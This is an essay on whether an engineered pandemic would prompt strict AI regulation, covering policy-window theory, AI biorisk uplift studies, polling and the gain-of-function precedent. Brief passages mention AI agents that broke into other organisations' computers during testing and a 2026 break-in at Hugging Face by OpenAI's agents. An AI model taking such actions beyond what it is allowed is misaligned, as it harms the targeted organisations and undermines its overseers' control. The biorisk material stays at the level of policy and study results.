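# An engineered pandemic as a warning shot for AI regulation

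## What a warning shot is and how an outbreak could involve AI

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event, short of final catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger hard to ignore. An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that people deliberately altered or built, whether released on purpose or by accident. Nobody has shown that any past pandemic began this way, though the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Many people who work on AI policy expect strict limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) only after a disaster, and the disaster they usually have in mind is a pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay, says a pandemic is "very often top-of-mind", but it also sets out eight tests for a successful warning shot and says a pandemic is unlikely to pass them all.

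The idea is that a disaster can move governments to act on a danger that had seemed abstract. The worst dangers that people attribute to AI lie in the future, and the harm so far is small by comparison, so a legislator who wants to restrict a profitable industry has little to show voters. A favourite precedent is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that Congress passed a major education act within a year of the launch, and that the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. The essay argues that a warning shot need not reveal anything new, because it works by making people grasp the significance of facts they already had. Sputnik is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants restraint, though, because the United States responded by going faster.

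People use the term "warning shot" loosely, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several competing definitions. The strictest limits it to a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people worry about later catastrophes. A "warning sign" is any event that raises such concern, harmful or not, and a "fire alarm" is one that creates common knowledge that it is now acceptable to act. An engineered pandemic that killed millions and made people fear what might follow would meet all of these definitions.

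*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the definition of a warning shot is circular, because people end up applying the term to whatever event convinces them. That seems right. If persuasion is part of the definition, the claim that a warning shot would lead to action is nearly true by definition and predicts nothing. We can avoid this problem by first describing the event (how many people died, who did it, and what part AI played) and then asking what governments would do.

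### How an event becomes a law

Political scientists have worked on that question for forty years, mostly using ideas from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed people who made health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis give the standard modern summary of his three streams in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream consists of the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that experts, officials and lobbyists have developed, sometimes years before anyone has a use for them. The political stream covers who is in office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the national mood.

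Major change becomes possible when all of these line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. Even then, someone has to connect them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, energy and money on a proposal they favour, and when a window opens they argue that it solves the problem that is suddenly getting attention.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. They point out that attention often shifts to the next problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand. A pandemic could draw attention to a problem with AI and perhaps change the political mood, but it could not create a bill that legislators already understand or a coalition willing to vote for it.

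Disasters enter Kingdon's account as "focusing events", a phrase he used loosely enough to cover a catastrophe, a symbol that catches on, or a politician's own bad experience. Thomas Birkland tightened it. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and his definition of a potential focusing event has several parts:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
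- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The word "potential" is used because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. Birkland has since grown more cautious about his theory. The early version implied that people learn about the underlying problem from disasters. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he argues that a large event becomes a symbol, which each side interprets to suit its goals. In his view, an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it does not create new politics or policies by itself. Opponents of action can also stall until the alarm fades and people begin to weigh the costs.

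A pandemic fits Birkland's definition badly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, found that COVID-19 was rare and harmful but did not meet the rest of the definition, because it built up over weeks, struck everywhere, and was known to American officials before the public. It still took over the agenda. Using quarterly data from 1995 to 2020, the paper estimated that each additional 1.7 million or so cases was associated with almost 70% more entries on emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and more than 300% more stories in the *New York Times*, though these figures rest on only nine months of the pandemic. Despite this attention, none of the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and August 2020 tried to prevent the next pandemic. They dealt with money, testing, care and flexibility for existing programmes.

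An engineered outbreak would probably start just as gradually, but the news that somebody had built the pathogen could break on a single day, months into the outbreak. That announcement would look much more like one of Birkland's events than the disease itself would. The announcement would depend on attribution, which means establishing where an outbreak came from, who caused it and whether AI helped.

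AI has already had one policy window, which followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot gained about 100 million users in two months. Its release was closer to Kingdon's symbol that catches on than to a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because nobody died and people who had vaguely heard that AI was advancing could now try it at home. Policy entrepreneurs moved quickly, and thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks.

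The political response depended a good deal on what legislation was already in progress. European Union legislators amended their draft AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Several governments without such a draft set up AI safety institutes to study and test models. The summit that Britain convened at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced a non-binding declaration, and no binding international agreement followed. The release also set off a commercial race to build bigger models.

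### Three different outbreaks

"AI-enabled pandemic" is a phrase that runs together events with quite different politics.

One way an outbreak could involve AI is if its makers used a biodesign tool to create the pathogen. Biodesign tools are AI models that have learned from biological data and that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Determining a single structure used to take a laboratory months or years. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, chatbots help more people become competent, but creating the new organisms that people fear would require design tools. These tools are hard to use. The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and soon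 got lost. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, from August 2026, reports that Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Creating a virus that attacks people would take many more steps, and the work still requires a great deal of manual labour.

In a chatbot-assisted outbreak, the pathogen might be one that is already known. The perpetrators would use an ordinary general-purpose model to explain and plan work that experts already know how to do, or to help with the logistics of an attack. The organism itself would show no sign that AI was involved, so any surviving evidence would be in the chat logs.

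The remaining possibility is an outbreak that people engineered without AI. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios that the scenario he worries about most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program". The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment says that China, North Korea and Russia probably keep the ability to produce and use traditional pathogens. Such programs don't need AI, but people might still blame AI for an outbreak, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that the perception that AI caused the harm is what matters politically.

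These distinctions will get harder to draw. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. The same product would then serve as both tutor and design tool. As AI use becomes routine, almost any laboratory will have used it for something, so investigators will have to decide how much AI help is enough to attribute an outbreak to AI.

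### From DNA orders to a ban

"Strict controls" can also mean very different things, ranging roughly from rules that leave AI companies alone to rules that stop their main business.

| Response | What it would require | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Sellers check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger | DNA and RNA suppliers |
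| Managed access | Only verified users reach a tool's most dangerous functions | Makers of biodesign tools |
| Testing duties | Developers test models for dangerous abilities and report what they find | Frontier AI companies |
| Licensing | Developers need official permission to build or release a model | Frontier AI companies |
| Pause or ban | Developers stop building more capable models, for a time or indefinitely | Frontier AI companies |

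Screening is the typical narrow response, a rule aimed only at the route the last disaster took. Testing requirements fall between narrow and sweeping regulation because they bind the big AI companies but let them continue their work. Sweeping regulation sets binding limits on building or releasing frontier AI in general, and licensing is its mildest form. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* endorses the strongest form, an "immediate and decisive halt" to advancing general AI capabilities.

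In early 2026, the United States lacked even the most basic safeguard, a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have made federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. President Trump rescinded it and promised a broader framework, but the deadline for that framework passed. Transformer found that the law did not require anyone to screen, though a Senate bill had recently been proposed. Managed access is difficult because most biodesign tools are open source, and developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The EU does impose duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but lawyers and researchers disagree over whether these duties cover biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) tests the claim that they do not by mapping the abilities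 of ESM3, a family of biodesign tools, onto the EU rules.

The regulation that an outbreak calls for depends on whether and how AI was involved. If a biodesign tool produced the pathogen, the obvious remedy is managed access to such tools. If the attackers got guidance from a chatbot, it is mandatory testing of chatbot models, and perhaps licensing. If no AI was involved, the natural response is DNA synthesis screening and stricter laboratory rules, neither of which applies to frontier models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, likewise makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis.

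None of the outbreaks on the list would lead directly to an AI pause. Someone would first have to persuade the public that the pandemic was one example of a wider danger from AI, even though an easier remedy would be available for the kind of deaths people had just seen. That remedy may well be the better one for biological risk. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what should be done to reduce that risk has nothing to do with AI.

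### How plausible is an AI-assisted attack?

No such attack is on record, so the estimates come from expert judgement and from trials of "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives to someone who wants to do harm. The most useful survey is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

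The same experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but it fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required synthesis screening. A simple model in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar figures. Under its assumptions about AI help, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model also relies partly on expert opinion, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

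*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment in which the non-profit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Some could use chatbots, while others had only the internet. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the three core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group. Forecasters had expected 27% and 12% respectively, according to the institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and most of them then slightly lowered the 2028 outbreak forecasts they had made in 2025. The models tested are now well over a year old.

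The age of those models may entirely explain the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. On one task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the chatbot group with getting a planning step right. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded in the lab. People who planned well may have been more able to begin with, so 41% is an upper limit on how often a typical novice would succeed with a workable plan. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

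AI already helps novices a lot with biology work outside the lab. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI as with the internet alone. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had only ten participants for the written tasks and 47 for the programming ones, so the figure is approximate. Developers' own trials can provide even weaker evidence. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared that model with a rival, Kimi K3, in a small planning exercise and concluded that neither gives novices material help. The result was not statistically significant, and a study of that size could easily miss a real effect.

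The larger doubt is whether a lack of knowledge ever held attackers back. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Fewer than a couple of dozen have occurred in history, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer, which is too few to show what the barrier is. Most of the specialists in that article worried more about a disgruntled virologist with AI than about an amateur, and trials on novices cannot measure how much AI would help such an expert. The cases that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, disclosed in September 2026 involved experts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five instances in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Anthropic blocked this use voluntarily, as no law required it to.

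## The case that a pandemic would bring strict controls on AI

Some heads of AI companies reportedly expect a disaster to bring strict controls on AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for stricter rules, told NDTV that one chief executive had privately called a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". In another interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell described an executive who saw the industry as an arms race that no company could leave and only governments could stop. Russell's own examples of such a disaster include "a small engineered pandemic". His account of the executive's views is second-hand, and he did not name the executive in either interview.

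People who dislike heavy regulation make much the same forecast. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns against "heavy-handed regulations" but also says that a single large AI disaster, in biotechnology or elsewhere, could destroy public trust and stall the industry. Agreement between the two camps is some evidence for the forecast. But the prediction also supported CNAS's argument against reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute, because fear of a backlash is a good reason for a pro-industry government to keep the institute.

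The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc makes the boldest version of this case in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022). The post answers a remark by the writer David Chapman that governments ignored the threat of pandemics even after COVID-19 killed millions, so they would probably ignore an AI disaster too. According to lc, the comparison fails because people regard disease as natural. After an outbreak they can complain only about "boring institutional failures", but after an accident with a technology, such as Three Mile Island, they can punish an industry. If the media could blame a big AI lab for millions of deaths, lc expects "a near shutdown of AI research". The rules would range in severity from the sort of approvals drug companies need to something like the licensing of a new nuclear plant.

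The full case, including arguments that others have added, is that mass death would make an abstract danger concrete. People would fear AI more because they don't understand it, and they would blame the big technology firms because they distrust them. AI companies have already said publicly that their products could help someone engineer a pandemic, so the public would have a ready explanation. Politicians who already wanted limits on AI would then use the shock to get them.

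### Many voters want rules, but few put them first

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure for February, 63%, though Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. YouGov's polling for *The Economist* (2026) found 71% in early May. At the low end, half of voters said "too fast" in a September poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

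Polls that ask about rules find majorities of a similar size. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found that 76% of 2,980 people said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of the Republicans among them. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

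People can say yes to questions like these without giving anything up. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 still chose careful development. They were divided on who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

Support also falls as the proposed measures become more severe, which favors testing requirements over a pause. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation after hearing about AI's present problems and future risks. They preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation"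 because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also accepted the specific measures, but some doubted that government would enforce them competently.

Stated support of this kind suggests that a legislator who votes for AI rules will probably not lose a seat over it. Whether anyone will lose a seat for doing nothing depends on how much voters care, which stated support does not measure. Navigator Research also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share that included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% by August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare.

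The argument from salience is strongest here because a disaster could make AI a higher priority for voters. Support for AI rules is already at two thirds or three quarters, so it could not rise very much. Legislators can safely disappoint that majority while its members vote on issues like the price of groceries, but would find it much harder if they voted on AI. Abstract warnings do not seem to have the same effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that high-profile statements about extinction increased the public's interest in AI regulation, despite their press coverage.

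But a pandemic would also make other issues more important to voters. People would worry about hospitals, wages and vaccines, roughly the issues Congress legislated on in 2020. They could care far more about AI than they do now and still rank it below the disease.

These polls also measure opinion before any such catastrophe has happened. A direct test would have some people read about an AI-assisted outbreak and others read something neutral, then ask everyone the same questions about AI rules. In the closest available experiment, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different accounts of AI's effect on the environment. Favourable accounts lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So a short text can change opinion on AI rules, but the change here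 was away from the strict controls the argument predicts. There would be plenty of favourable material during an outbreak too, such as stories about AI speeding up a vaccine, and Navigator Research found that health and science is already what makes people most hopeful about AI.

### Who would get the blame

Ignorance of AI may make people more afraid of it, but it does not seem to be why they want it regulated. In Navigator Research's poll, 58% of those who seldom or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful, against 26% of frequent users, though anxious people may simply avoid AI. Views on regulation differed much less. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 73% of daily users and 76% of non-users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour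 of regulating it.

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans do not trust big tech companies "at all" to act in society's interest, although the question was about data centres. They call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a seven-country study, found no significant link between people's trust in technology firms and how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, "that AI requires regulation". Those who wanted regulation were the people who saw AI as a high risk. The two results may be compatible, since the countries and the questions differ. If the seven-country result is right, distrust would help determine whom people blamed after a disaster but add little to the demand for rules.

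A YouGov poll in Britain gives some idea of whom the public would blame. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, 56% of Britons said the company that built and deployed the system was most responsible, compared with 14% who chose the individual researchers or engineers and 8% who chose the government. The poll also found that 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% wanted stricter government rules on testing.

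Unlike that story, an engineered pandemic released on purpose would have a human villain. A terrorist or a hostile state is a more obvious target for anger than the company whose chatbot answered some of the attacker's questions. When a commenter pressed for details, lc described a different disaster, in which a big technology company sells faulty AI agents that turn on people and kill many of them, leaving the grieving families with nobody else to hate. The argument applies best to a pandemic if the company looks reckless, for instance because it released a dangerous biodesign tool with no safeguards over its own staff's objections.

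The companies' own statements would make recklessness easier to allege. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If such people had an easy way to kill millions, Amodei added, sooner or later one of them would do it. In December 2025 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. A journalist covering an outbreak, or a lawyer suing over one, would only need to quote these statements. The statements might also do more than popular culture to prepare the public for the idea of AI helping someone commit mass murder. People in the Engagious sessions talked about *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which are about machines that rebel rather than people who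 use AI to kill.

But the same statements also offer the companies a defence, because Amodei's sentence attributes the malice to the user. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI, imagines how AI labs might respond after a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon. They could say that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a smarter one.

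The last step in the argument depends on politicians. If Anyone Builds It notes that some American officials already wanted to topple the government of Iraq before the September 11 attacks, which gave them an excuse even though Iraq had little or no part in them. In the same way, politicians might use a fairly small AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence, but they would have to be in office and prepared beforehand. Politicians of either party seem able to claim the issue. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. According to lc, politicians would compete to condemn Big Tech most visibly. That is plausible, but they could do so without passing a law.

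### If AI had no part in it

Even a pandemic that people engineered without AI could lead to strict controls on AI, though few people have developed this argument. Sceptics can now say that nobody has ever been shown to have made a pandemic. After such an outbreak they could no longer say so, and legislators would have to ask what would make the next one easier to engineer. AI would be one answer, because AI companies have themselves named this risk.

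A little arithmetic makes the point stronger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, virologist-level AI raised the experts' estimate of the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Suppose that a real attack convinced people that the starting figure was more like 2%. If AI still multiplied the risk by five, it would now add eight percentage points instead of 1.2. The outbreak would have revealed nothing about AI, and yet the case for controlling AI would be several times stronger. (The multiplier might well shrink, though, if the attack showed that people could manage perfectly well on their own.)

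Legislators do not usually reason this way, and they would have more direct targets than AI. Even lc, who is so confident about a disaster caused by an AI lab, expected only a "small scale increase" in concern about AI after a disaster from some other novel technology, and was unsure even of that. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, is also a discouraging precedent. If Anyone Builds It points out that a laboratory leak remained a plausible explanation for COVID-19, and that this research still continued "largely unfettered" around the world as of August 2025, although the United States was inclined to stop funding it. Proof that a pandemic was engineered would be much more powerful than suspicion of a leak, but the resulting restrictions would fall first on laboratories and DNA suppliers. Legislators would be more likely to add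 a clause on AI to a biosecurity law, perhaps requiring managed access to biodesign tools, than to create a licensing system for frontier models.

### A change in the companies instead

Whatever governments did, the shock might also lead AI developers to test their models for longer, cut off help with risky biology or slow down, because they were frightened or feared lawsuits. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island. The company responsible for an AI disaster would "at a minimum" close its AI research, in lc's view.

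*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model of the race to build human-level AI to argue that a warning shot alone would change little. Suppose that the winner's payoff is W, the loser's is S, and a catastrophe that would reduce each payoff by D happens with probability p, whoever wins. Winning is then worth W − pD and losing is worth S − pD, so the advantage of winning is W − S, which doesn't depend on D. A warning shot may convince every company that D is far larger than it had thought, but each still has the same reason to race.

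A frightening event can even make things worse. If a company believes that the catastrophe is less likely if it wins (probability p₁) than if its rival wins (p₂), the advantage of winning becomes W − S + (p₂ − p₁)D, which grows as D grows. A company that is sure of its own judgement would therefore respond to the event by speeding up. The paper concludes that a warning shot works only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for the company that causes the harm.

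The assumption that everyone suffers equally fits a catastrophe that kills everyone better than it fits an outbreak. If investigators found that one company's chatbot had helped the attackers, that company would face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals carried on, so the losses would not cancel out across companies. Companies would therefore have a real incentive to change, but mainly to avoid being the next culprit. That would mean blocking biological questions more strictly and keeping better records of who asked them. This incentive would give them much less reason to stop building more capable models, and none if nobody could trace the help to a particular company.

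### Hoping for a disaster

People who think a disaster is the likeliest route to regulation may come to wish for one, and some advocates have done so publicly. John Sherman, a journalist whom the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired in 2025 as its director of public engagement, has said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." In the 2022 post, lc was more guarded, sympathising with people who hope that a bungled AI "only kills 10 million people instead of all of us", so that humanity might get a second chance. This hope sounds ugly, but for someone who thinks extinction is the likely alternative, it is a calculation about saving lives.

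Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, rejects the hope for a warning shot outright in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Elmore calls the hope callous and says the movement exists to prevent disasters. One reader suggested that advocates could instead hope for "windows of opportunity" and keep proposals ready for them, and Elmore had no objection. A person can expect a disaster and prepare for it without wanting it, as a fire brigade does. Wanting it also lets opponents say that the people warning about mass death are looking forward to it.

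There are also practical objections to hoping for a disaster. Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. How much advocates gain from a disaster depends on how well they have already explained the danger, so hoping for one saves them no work. Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI risk, told lc that the post's title was too confident and that a warning shot could plausibly either delay dangerous AI or bring it closer. Bensinger thought that if a shock did put a society on the right course, that society must already have been very close to it. Another commenter feared that a panicked Congress would accidentally outlaw useful safety work.

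Concern about AI is also growing without a mass-casualty event. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues tripled in ten months. Those months included the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but no AI disaster close to the scale of a pandemic. Deliberate demonstrations might speed this up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. This is hard to do in biology, because a more convincing demonstration would also teach an attacker more.

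## The case that it would not, or would speed AI up

Nate Soares thinks governments have already failed a practice run for an AI warning shot. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to frontier AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In early 2021 Soares was urging people who worried about AI to do everything they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risks after COVID-19. By 2022 Soares judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing". The main exhibit was gain-of-function research on pathogens, which the world had come nowhere near banning. The argument from there to AI goes roughly like this:

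1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had every reason to stop research that might start another pandemic.
2. A ban on gain-of-function research should have been easy. Much of the work ran on public money, and its defenders were a few researchers who found it interesting and thought it might help.
3. Governments did not ban it, although people tried hard to persuade them.
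4. Limits on AI would be far harder to win, because companies stand to make enormous profits by going faster and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. So a warning shot will probably not get governments to bring AI under control.

The last step needs the extra premise that a government which fails an easy task will also fail a harder one of the same kind. Soares concluded that anyone who expects governments to come to their senses after a shock has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

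### How much one failure proves

People who replied to Soares objected that governments are large and uneven, and sometimes succeed at a hard task while failing at an easier one. COVID-19 is also a single case, and how much it should change anyone's mind depends on how easy the ban really was. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you initially think governments are equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive to shocks. If a responsive government had only a 40% chance of banning this research within three years, and an unresponsive one 10%, then the absence of a ban lowers the probability that governments are responsive from 50% to 40%. If a responsive government had a 90% chance instead, the absence of a ban lowers that probability to 10%. Soares reasons as if the second set of numbers were right. But a commenter with experience of policy work wrote that activists normally allow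 six to ten years for a significant reform, and Soares was writing less than three years after the outbreak.

The commenters also looked for harder things that governments had managed. They suggested the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases, the Y2K computer repairs, and the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Most of these offer little reassurance about AI. One participant recalled a researcher's summary that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons were of little use against a strong army, and the gases had good substitutes. Nuclear weapons are a better example because many states would have liked to have them, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting them and had the power to pressure those countries. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the leading countries themselves, and the technology,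 unlike a nuclear arsenal, earns money for its owners.

Several commenters also doubted Premise 3's claim that people tried hard. They asked which campaigns had failed and got few examples. The clearest was a $30 billion fund for pandemic preparedness that dropped out of President Biden's spending plans, which one person blamed on a lack of grassroots pressure. At conferences of effective altruists, the movement Soares had been advising, far more people were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and few of those interested in biological risk worked on gain-of-function research. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* adds that before COVID-19 most of the public did not know such research existed. AI regulation has many more advocates, and most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so AI looks like the easier case, at least on public support.

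A defender of Soares answered that matching governments' best past performance wouldn't help much if controlling advanced AI is harder than anything they have ever done. That is a good answer if the goal is a worldwide halt, but a poor one if it is mandatory testing, which the EU already requires for the most capable models.

### The ban that came later

In 2022, a commenter asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change the forecast. No restriction came that quickly, but the United States has since prohibited federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research, so premise 3 is no longer true as stated.

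The first new rules came in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), COVID-19 and concern about American-funded work in Wuhan led the Biden administration to send more experiments to special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. The rules were due to start on May 6, 2025, but never took effect. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. But the deadline passed with no new policy, and Reason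 (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky work on viruses.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Researchers must attest in writing that their proposals don't include prohibited experiments, and an institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the NIH called it the first explicit prohibition on such research.

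So a pandemic did lead to a limited ban, but the executive order took more than five years and the policy about six and a half. The ban covers only one country and one source of money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take an act of Congress. For privately funded research, the policy provides only for a working group to explore options. How strict the policy will be in practice is unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

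Soares was also slightly wrong about the defenders, because gain-of-function research does have an organised lobby. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. But the lobby was small and lost, which fits the broader point that the industry was easy to restrict.

An election defeated the virologists. The New Atlantis describes a slow tightening of the rules from 2011 to 2024, followed by a sudden turn towards a blanket ban after Trump won. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* ties the 2025 order to the belief that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which had by then become a partisan cause. In August 2025, If Anyone Builds It suggested that this politicisation might have left the world worse placed to deal with the research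 than before the pandemic. In the United States, it seems to have had the opposite effect. COVID-19 did little, if anything, to persuade the experts and officials who ran the system, but it created a constituency that replaced them.

An earlier American response is harder to reconcile with Soares's argument because it came so quickly. In the summer of 2014, the CDC accidentally exposed staff at a laboratory in Atlanta to anthrax and shipped samples contaminated with bird flu, and somebody found old vials of smallpox in a cardboard box at the NIH. None of these mishaps started an outbreak. Yet that autumn the government paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, a
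 step that COVID-19 took years to bring about.

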